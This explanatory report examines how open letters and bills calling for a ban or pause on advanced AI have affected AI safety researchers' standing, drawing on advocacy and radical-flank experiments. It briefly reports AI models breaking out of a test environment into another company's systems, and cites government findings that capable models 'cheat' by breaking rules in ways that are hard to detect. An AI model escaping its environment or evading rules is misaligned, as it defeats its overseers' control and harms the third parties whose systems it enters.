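# How Calls to Ban Advanced AI Have Affected the Standing of AI Safety Researchers

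## Who are AI safety researchers, and what have ban advocates called for?

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Their work ranges from stopping chatbots from explaining how to make weapons to keeping a future system under human control even if it is more capable than its makers. Since March 2023, some of them, along with many people outside the field, have asked governments to forbid or halt the development of the most advanced AI. Safety researchers disagree about whether these requests have damaged their peers' trust in them or made it respectable to voice worries they once kept private. Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly, so the debate relies on surveys, careers, grants and accounts from the people involved.

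### The researchers and the people who judge them

Developers train modern AI systems on very large amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and the training can produce results they did not want. Alignment researchers try to make systems pursue the aims people intend. Interpretability researchers look inside a trained model to work out how it arrives at its answers. Others test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before release, or design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute study what they call cheating, when a model strays outside its task or breaks rules it was told to follow. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports the Institute's finding that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

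Some AI safety researchers study existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They usually worry about superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. By most accounts, nobody has built it. A lot of safety research has no particular connection to existential risk, and a researcher can spend a career making models robust to malicious inputs without holding a view on extinction.

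Safety researchers work in universities (at Yoshua Bengio's institute Mila in Montreal, for instance), in government, and in non-profits such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own. Many work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. So a good part of the field is paid by the companies whose work a ban would restrict, and much of the rest depends on them for access to the models it studies.

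Here, a researcher's standing means how far others trust their judgement and are willing to publish, hire, fund, consult or work with them. Four audiences matter most. Machine learning academics review papers, train students and decide which questions count as serious. Frontier developers hire researchers and control access to their models. Non-profits depend on funders, mainly a few philanthropic foundations, which also pay for some university research. Policy groups, meaning think tanks and government advisers, choose whose warnings reach ministers. These audiences want different things, so signing a call for a ban may hurt a researcher's standing with one and improve it with another.

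### The public letters, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in mid-March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, then published an open letter dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research.

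Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatories at the launch on 29 March, and the total later reached 31,810. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, signed. So did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Safety researchers were a small part of the list from the start. Some of the AI ethics researchers whose work the Institute had cited objected within days.

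Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that had worked on alignment since long before it was an academic subject. His article in TIME that same week, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, track sales of specialised chips, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. The air strike proposal became the best-known part of the article. The two most prominent calls of 2023, one for a six-month pause and the other for an indefinite shutdown enforced by air strikes if necessary,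 therefore reached the public in the same week, which matters when assessing how these calls affected researchers' reputations.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that the world should make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority", and ranked that danger with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) lists among its signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, and hundreds of other researchers and industry leaders. None of those three chief executives had signed the pause letter. The statement doesn't ask anyone to stop anything, which is probably a large part of why they could sign it. It is a useful comparison for the rest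 of this report because the field's most established people endorsed its most alarming claim without attaching a demand. If the claim about extinction alone had damaged researchers' standing, the May statement ought to have damaged it too.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (its own list of letters gives a September date). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes a coalition of AI pioneers, Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders. The signatories' political range was far wider than in 2023, and included the former Trump adviser Steve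 Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, which set a time limit, the statement sets conditions for ending the prohibition. These could take decades to meet, and the statement does not specify who would certify a consensus.

### The bills of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported similar intrusions by its own models. After these disclosures, legislators in two countries put the demand for a ban into draft laws within about two weeks of each other.

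The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK, and give the government powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", the systems and resources that could lead to it. Sobel and ControlAI intend it as a first step towards an international agreement. The bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, without mentioning intelligence, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible.

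More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. The government declined to back it, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel has given a larger figure of over 125 parliamentarians, but they support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is milder than a ban.

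The bill was due its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government help, and often never get debating time. This one seems to have had none, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a tipping point and proposed international agreement on four guardrails, including human control and independent checks on developers, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This brought him somewhat closer to the campaigners' view of the problem, but a ban was not one of the guardrails.

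Senator Bernie Sanders filed the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar filed its House counterpart a day later. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold for the pause as 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that, so the pause would apply to systems that the 2023 letter would not have covered. Companies could neither train nor modify covered systems during the pause, and individuals who recklessly broke certain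 provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

Some of the bill's endorsers work for the companies it would restrict. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), named Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who said he was not speaking for his employer.

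Both versions remain in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends. Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control both chambers after winning them in November's midterm elections, which makes a hearing more likely, but passing the legislation will be harder. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Democrats will have 56 senators. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals that compete with Sanders and Casar's. They would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones,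 a much narrower power than banning a whole class of systems in advance.

### Ban, pause and pacing

People use "ban" and "pause" loosely, which matters when interpreting the evidence. In this report, a ban is a legal prohibition on building superintelligence, either indefinitely or until stated conditions are met. A pause is a temporary halt to training the most capable systems. Pacing, a term that the heads of several frontier developers adopted in September 2026, means slowing frontier development without stopping it. Where a source groups bans and pauses together, this report uses "calls to stop" for both.

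People have confused calls for a pause with calls for a ban from the beginning. In March 2023, a Fortune headline called the proposed six-month pause a "6-month ban". Within two days, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute had not asked for a pause or ban on all AI research. Even sympathetic readers mix the two terms. Hunt, a Labour peer who supports the 2025 statement, calls it a demand that work be "paused".

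It is tempting to line the three up from mild to severe, with pacing at one end and a ban at the other. That is not quite right. A ban on superintelligence alone forbids something that does not yet exist, and could leave most commercial AI untouched. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, sells ControlAI's American draft on exactly this ground: other AI development, for defence and for economic competitiveness, would carry on. The pause of 2023 was shorter but would have interrupted work that engineers were doing that month. A company might well find the pause more threatening. An academic who regards superintelligence as science fiction might find the ban sillier, and think worse of the colleague who signed for it. (The restrictions on precursors complicate this, because a broad reading of "precursor" could take in a lot of ordinary research.)

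Campaigners stress that a ban differs from pacing. Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, argues that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction, because companies would reach the same point later. According to TechRadar, OpenAI thinks developers should gradually raise the limit on capability as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders wants a fixed limit.

Most of the evidence from 2023 concerns how academics, journalists and companies reacted to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. The main exception is the reaction to Yudkowsky's article. Applying findings about researchers who signed the letter to researchers who endorse a ban in 2026 is a fairly shaky inference, because both the demand and the technology have changed so much.

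### Who campaigns, and who does not

Four groups do most of the organised campaigning. ControlAI lobbies legislators and drafts bills for them. MIRI, which has turned from technical research to public argument, wants an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises lawful protests and calls for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, which has included blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

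Of the four, only MIRI began as a research organisation. Many safety researchers belong to none of them and have signed nothing, and alarm about extinction does not reliably predict who will sign. Evan Hubinger works on alignment at Anthropic, which trains frontier models. In September 2026 he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Bannon and Rice signed in support of a prohibition but had done no safety research, so the ban campaign's most visible supporters and the research field overlap only in part.

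## How could ban advocacy raise or lower a researcher's standing?

A ban campaign can affect a researcher's reputation in two ways, because campaigners and researchers only partly overlap. If she signs a call for a ban, colleagues may trust her work less, or more. Even if she signs nothing, they may judge her by what Yudkowsky wrote in TIME or what Stop AI did outside OpenAI's offices. Psychologists and sociologists have run experiments on both situations, mostly about climate change and almost entirely with members of the public. The results show which effects are plausible and roughly how large they might be, but they don't settle whether a machine learning professor on a hiring committee would react the same way.

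Most of these experiments compare average answers under two conditions. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, and call the result d. As a rough guide, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Backing a policy

Scientists who ask for a particular law risk being suspected of reading the evidence to suit it, but in one experiment the public's reaction depended on the policy. In the summer of 2014 John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography and a single Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, as one of the team explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* The post varied across six levels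 of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Wilson could discuss policy options, urge people to act or recommend one specific measure without losing credibility. Readers grew more suspicious only when he called for new nuclear power plants, as Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reported.

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) then tested other subjects in *Controversy matters*. They had 2,453 American adults read a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He either only described the danger or also made a legislative proposal, which was mild (such as signs about hand-washing) or contentious. Calling for compulsory annual flu shots lowered his credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The contentious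 proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and those on climate and marijuana made no reliable difference. Readers found the climate proposal nearly as controversial as the flu one, so controversy alone can't explain the loss. The flu proposal may have hurt his credibility because an annual injection for every reader is an unusually personal demand, though that is a guess.

Backing a party's candidate seems to do far more damage than backing a policy. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the endorsement's effects on 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in Nature as an informed source by 0.85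 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. When offered articles about vaccines, 37% of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for Nature's, and the endorsement cut that by 14 percentage points. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 and 0.05 standard deviations on the same measures.

In the same experiment, Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations on the same two questions. This is fairly direct evidence of stigma by association, since the message participants read did not say that those scientists had endorsed anyone. Zhang also asked people beforehand how likely they thought it was that Nature had endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, the loss of trust was two to three times as large for those who had thought it very unlikely as for those who were sure of it, which suggests that learning of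 the endorsement caused the loss. If colleagues react similarly, signing a ban statement would do little harm to the standing of a researcher whose views everyone already knows, and more to that of a researcher nobody had suspected of holding them.

Some calls for a ban look more partisan than others. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, so signing it reveals little about a person's party. An American researcher who endorses the Sanders and Casar bill reveals more, and Zhang's results are probably the better guide in her case.

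Scientists can also lose credibility through activism that has no link to a political party. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, asked 491 Americans to read profiles of two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to legislators, and the other gave interviews and public talks. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 out of 7, d = 0.15) but agreed with the two about equally. In a second experiment, 636 Americans compared a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking railway wagons with one who taught and organised lectures. The gaps were much larger. Participants trusted the activist's expertise less (d = 0.63) and rated the activist's findings less credible (6.71 against 8.15 on a scale from 0 to 10, d = 0.54). Their trust in the whole research field also dropped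 (d = 0.25).

These figures probably overstate how much credibility a researcher would lose with the same audience by signing a statement. Every participant saw both profiles, which sharpens the contrast. In the first experiment, the activist also said that research and politics were closely aligned, while the other scientist claimed to speak as a neutral expert, so the wording may account for some of the gap. Signing a statement is also milder than going to rallies or getting arrested. However, some earlier experiments that found no penalty had compared activists only with other kinds of advocate. Thürmer and colleagues reused the arrest story from one of them and got similar credibility scores for the arrested scientist. The penalty appeared once they added a scientist who did no activism.

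### Failed forecasts and forbidden work

Ban advocates usually justify their urgency with a forecast, which can be wrong or can look wrong because the disaster hasn't happened yet. The closest experiment comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science*, researchers collected real statements by scientists that had later proved mostly right or mostly wrong. The same scientists had made both kinds. In a pretest on a little over a hundred people, those who read the wrong statements trusted science less than those who read the right ones, by d = 0.74 overall and d = 0.63 for expertise. These gaps are large, but the sample was small, and some of the difference may come from people who thought better of scientists after reading correct predictions.

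Pandemic forecasts can be checked within weeks or months, but a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone has no set date for checking it. Colleagues who want to judge a researcher's record will look instead at her nearer-term claims, such as how soon AI systems will manage some task or how dangerous the next model will be. If she signs a collective statement, they may also hold her responsible for the predictions of the people who promoted it. Her record could also raise her standing. Someone who had warned for years that models would break out of their test environments looked like a better forecaster after the summer of 2026.

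We can learn least from the experiments about hostility from people whose work a ban would forbid. Very few of the Americans who read about Dr Wilson can have worked for a power company, and none of them stood to lose a research programme. Thürmer and colleagues measured reactance, a person's tendency to resent rules and advice, and found that it made no difference to how participants rated the rally-goer. But the rally-goer wasn't proposing to outlaw anything the participants did for a living. In AI, the people who judge a safety researcher may train large models themselves, or have students who hope to do so professionally. The climate experiments therefore probably give too optimistic a picture for AI, since the people who review a climate scientist's work rarely work in the oil industry.

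### Tainted by the radicals, or flattered by them

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's more extreme members change how people see its moderates. The public may lump everyone together and think worse of the moderates, or the moderates may look sensible by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term in 1984, studied the funding of American civil rights organisations in the 1960s. According to Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest, he found that the presence of more radical black organisations brought moderate ones an influx of white donations. Haines's study is unusual in looking at funders, whose opinion matters a good deal to AI safety researchers. But its evidence is historical, and the moderates may have received more money for other reasons.

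Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tried to isolate the effect in two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants first read about a group that had either moderate or radical aims and used either moderate or radical tactics. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants then read about a second, moderate group, described the same way to everyone. They supported this group more if the first group had used radical tactics. Support was 5.25 against 5.01 in the animal rights experiment, and 73.15 against 69.31 in the climate experiment, which used a longer scale. Both differences are about a seventh of a standard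 deviation.

Support for the moderate group did not reliably depend on how radical the other group's aims were. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. Most ban advocacy combines a radical aim with ordinary tactics such as open letters, private members' bills and meetings with legislators. If the result carries over, Stop AI's blockades might make other safety researchers look reasonable, but the superintelligence statement would have little effect on their standing. Radical aims did greatly reduce support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group was 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals and 4.46 when it wanted better farms. A researcher who demands a ban could therefore lose standing while colleagues who demand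 less neither gain nor lose.

Simpson and colleagues point out that participants in their study read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes them more likely to contrast the groups. In ordinary life people hear about them weeks apart, and may carry a bad impression of one over to the other. They also note that opponents can deliberately tie moderates to radicals, which might cancel or reverse the benefit.

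The best-known test outside the laboratory involved Just Stop Oil, a British group that blockaded the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth (estimate 0.14, standard error 0.05) and to support it more (estimate 0.09, standard error 0.03). Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the findings in Nature Sustainability as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Simpson had also led the 2022 experiments, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

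The survey had no comparison group. The UN climate conference COP27 opened the day before the blockade began, and Social Change Lab credits the conference with a rise in support for climate policies over the same fortnight. It argues that the link with Friends of the Earth must have a separate cause, because growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies. This is reasonable, but someone who started following environmental news that week could easily have learned about both organisations from it.

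Other experiments have mostly failed to find that radical groups raise support for moderate ones. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preregistered experiment (the researchers fixed their analysis in advance), 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme actions lowered support for the protesters, for joining the movement and for climate policies, and moderate groups gained nothing. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British experiment about university catering, but only lowered support for the radicals in an American one about fracking. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, on 178 Australian students and 511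 British adults, which found that people turned against extreme protesters but found no evidence that they turned against the wider movement.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, concludes that radicals commonly help moderates and commonly harm them, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. The evidence overall suggests that moderates gain a little support in some settings and lose some in others. The only fairly confident prediction is that the radicals themselves will lose support. Inflammatory rhetoric may have the same effects. The experiments in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* treated it as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic. By that standard, Yudkowsky's call to destroy rogue data centres by air strike was arguably a tactic as well as a demand.

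Clara Vandeweerdt's research, described by the University of Copenhagen (2025), found that people ranked climate change as more important after seeing coverage of disruptive protests, but some became less willing to support the protesters' specific demand. If AI protests had a similar effect, the public would become more worried about superintelligence but less supportive of a ban. Safety researchers who work on the problem without endorsing a ban might then gain standing.

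*Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, a short essay, reverses the theory by describing how moderates can make others look radical. It imagines a group exploring a cave that has begun to collapse. Some want to press on and others want to leave. When a third party proposes helmets, the people who want to leave start to look like extremists, though their opinion hasn't changed. Pacing could have the same effect on support for a pause. In 2023, a researcher who favoured a six-month halt stood between those who wanted no limits and those who wanted a permanent shutdown. After the heads of several developers endorsed slowing down in September 2026, the same researcher stands further from the respectable middle. The essay offers no data, but it illustrates how a researcher's position can come to seem more or less radical without her doing anything.

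### Whether asking for a ban sounds sincere

A researcher who warns of human extinction but asks only for better testing may leave people wondering whether she believes her own warning. Calling for a ban would remove that doubt, because the demand would be as drastic as the danger. By the same logic, the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 ought to have seemed insincere to some readers, because the chief executives who signed it kept building advanced AI.

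Thürmer and colleagues' experiments count against this idea. Participants rated the arrested scientist more hypocritical than the lecturer (2.49 against 1.75 out of 7, d = 0.52). They also trusted the arrested scientist's integrity less (d = 0.47) and thought this scientist cared slightly less about the environment (d = 0.19). The hypocrisy gap between the rally-goer and the lecturer was tiny (d = 0.10).

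Still, the experiments don't isolate the effect of what a scientist demands. The arrested scientist urged drastic action to avoid the worst of climate change, while the lecturer calmly answered students' questions, so the two profiles differed in alarm as well as in what the scientists did about it. A proper test would give both scientists the same fear and vary only the demand. The effect of expressing fear is also unclear. *Narratives of hope and concern?* notes that few studies have looked at what happens to climate scientists' credibility when they talk about their own views and feelings.

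Self-interest may matter more than consistency. Beall and colleagues cite a well-established finding that people trust a speaker who seems to argue against her own interest and distrust one who seems to serve it. An OpenAI researcher who endorses a bill that would halt OpenAI's training runs seems to argue against her own interest. Academic safety researchers who signed the 2023 letter were in a more awkward position, because the letter also called for public funding for technical safety research, and sceptics could point to that as a motive.

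### Who speaks first

Researchers may also keep quiet about their worries because they expect colleagues to think less of them for speaking up. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for this kind of behavior, in which people misrepresent their private beliefs in public because of social pressure. When many people do this at once, each sees nobody who agrees and concludes that speaking up would hurt their standing. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such situations by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

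Suppose ten researchers are worried. The first will speak publicly once one other person has spoken, the second once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs ten. If nobody has spoken yet, all ten stay silent, and an outsider would conclude that the field isn't worried.

Suppose ten researchers will each speak only after enough other people have. The first needs one other voice, the second needs two, and so on up to ten. If one outside campaigner speaks, the first researcher will too, which prompts the second, and so on until all ten have spoken. But suppose researchers fear being taken for the campaigner's allies, and each now needs one more voice than before. The thresholds then run from two to eleven, and no researcher speaks. In this case, the higher thresholds exactly cancel the effect of the campaigner's added voice.

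Small changes to the example give very different results:

| Change to the example | Thresholds | Outside voices | Researchers who speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stigma raises every threshold except the first researcher's | 1, then 3 to 11 | 1 | 1 |
| The stigma raises every threshold by one, and a second campaigner adds no further stigma | 2 to 11 | 2 | 10 |
| No stigma, but the fourth researcher is more cautious and needs five others | 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, then 6 to 10 | 1 | 3 |
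| No campaigner, but a serious AI incident lowers every threshold by one | 0 to 9 | 0 | 10 |

In the second row, another campaigner helps only if the stigma doesn't grow with the number of campaigners. If each one adds a voice but also raises every threshold by one, no number of them will start the chain. The third row shows how much can depend on one cautious person in the middle. Two fields with almost identical private opinions could look completely different from outside, so a sudden run of public warnings doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

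The example also assumes that any voice counts. In practice, a researcher may feel protected by Geoffrey Hinton's signature but not by a television celebrity's. If only fellow scientists count, an outside campaigner adds stigma but offers no protection. Eminent researchers who signed early, such as Bengio, may therefore have mattered more than the number of signatures. The model can't show whether safety researchers really did break their silence after 2023, which would require a record of who said what.

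### Fellow scientists as judges

A scientist needs credibility both with the public and with other scientists, the only people who can assess whether her work is sound. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes between the two. All the effect sizes above concern the public. The limited evidence on scientists points to a milder reaction. Thürmer and colleagues cite surveys in which scientists took a generally positive view of environmental activism, and only about 10% worried that joining protests might conflict with their role. But climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that climate change is real and serious, while machine learning academics have no such agreement about the risk of extinction. Climate scientists' tolerance of activist colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how machine learning academics would react.

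There are two grounds for extrapolating, neither of them firm. The first is that Thürmer and colleagues found sympathetic audiences more forgiving. Participants who were activists themselves rated the arrested scientist's credibility at 8.10 and the lecturer's at 8.88. The other participants rated them at 5.98 and 7.79, a gap more than twice as large. So signing would probably damage a researcher's standing more in a department that regards superintelligence as science fiction than in one that doesn't. The second is that peers usually know more about a researcher's work than survey participants do. A reviewer who has read ten of someone's papers has less reason to revise his opinion because of an open letter than one who has read none. If that is right, the harm falls mainly on doctoral students and other newcomers, and the famous signatories, whose careers are easiest to follow, are poor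 evidence of it.

### Measuring the effect

Measuring the effect of ban advocacy on researchers' standing requires knowing their standing before and after, and how it would have changed anyway. The usual method is to match each researcher who signed a letter calling for a ban with a non-signatory who had a similar field, seniority, employer and publication record, and then compare the changes. Suppose colleagues rated the signatories' judgement at 6.0 out of 10 before a letter and 5.8 afterwards, while ratings of their matched partners rose from 6.0 to 6.3. Without the letter, the signatories' ratings would presumably also have risen by 0.3, so the letter lowered their ratings by an estimated 0.5.

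If stigma by association also damaged colleagues who didn't sign the letter, the partners' scores are already too low, and the comparison captures only the extra penalty for signing. Choosing partners from another field, such as robotics, avoids this problem but creates another, because interest in the two fields changes for different reasons. Selection is also a problem. Hinton and Bengio could sign things that would have been too risky for a postdoctoral researcher, and someone about to leave academia has less to lose than someone applying for jobs in it. Simpson and colleagues add that causation can be reversed in movements, because radicals may escalate to stand out when moderates are already gaining support.

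The effects of advocacy are hardest to separate from the effects of events, because campaigns tend to follow events closely. The pause letter appeared about two weeks after GPT-4, which by itself gave academics a reason to take AI risk more seriously. Sobel's and Sanders's bills followed soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' intrusions. A professor who respected safety researchers more in October 2026 than in June may have been reacting to the intrusions, to the bills, or to the company heads who had just endorsed pacing. Growing capabilities and alarming incidents probably raise the standing of the whole field, so they could hide a loss caused by the calls for a ban or make it look like a gain. COP27 confounded the Just Stop Oil survey in the same way, on a smaller scale.

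Matching helps only if an incident benefits signatories and non-signatories equally, and it probably doesn't, because people who had demanded a halt can claim to have been right. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could ask machine learning academics to rate the same paper or job application, with a ban statement listed among the applicant's public activities in half the copies. This would cost little and would separate the effect of the signature from that of other events that year. However, it would measure first impressions of a stranger, while much of the field's debate is about what happens to people everybody already knows.

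## How did machine learning academics and AI ethics researchers answer the calls to stop?

Academics began responding to the pause letter of March 2023 almost immediately, and several named colleagues they thought were mistaken. Some objected to the six-month pause, some to the forecast behind it, and some to the people who had signed. Only objections to the people are direct evidence about standing, because a professor may think a moratorium unworkable and still want to hire someone who asked for it. Objections to the forecast are harder to classify, because researchers who study existential risk base their work on the possibility that AI will escape human control. A colleague who calls this a fantasy is also judging their work, intentionally or not.

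### The researchers whose work the letter cited

The letter cited research papers as evidence that AI could endanger society, and some of the people who had written them were unhappy to be cited. The best known of these papers was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued that large language models string words together by probability, without understanding them, and reproduce the prejudices in their training data. The linguist Emily Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four replied on 31 March 2023 in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google.

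The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. They thought its "powerful digital minds" were imaginary, and that talk of them distracted from exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also called longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a leading moral priority, a dangerous ideology, and said the Future of Life Institute held it.

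They wrote that the Institute's letter had not surprised them but that they were "dismayed to see the number of computing professionals who have signed". They also said that decisions about AI should not be up to academics who are enjoying an "AI summer" and depend on Silicon Valley for money. This is the clearest public evidence from 2023 that signatories lost respect by signing. As in Zhang's experiment, surprise probably made the loss of trust larger. The Institute had little standing to lose with these critics, and ordinary computer scientists had more. But they were criticizing computing professionals in general, and most of the signatories did no safety research.

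Mitchell also objected to the policy, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She thought the letter's account of AI benefited the Institute's supporters, and called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Institute. It gave about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Bender mostly criticized the letter's forecast. She called the letter "just dripping with AI hype" and wrote that nobody had developed a digital mind or was trying to, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*.

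Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a University of Connecticut computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as nuclear war, and that less dramatic risks never get the same "Hollywood-level attention". She disputed the letter's priorities but did not attack anyone's character. Tegmark, the Institute's president, answered that citing a researcher implied only that she supported the sentence that cited her, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. That is a reasonable defence of the citations, but Dori-Hacohen's objection was about which risks get attention. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter.

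### Ng, LeCun and the objection to stopping research

Some of the best-known machine learning academics objected to any halt in research. Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford and co-founded Google Brain, accepted that AI has risks but called the moratorium a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that letting them halt technologies they did not understand would harm competition and innovation.

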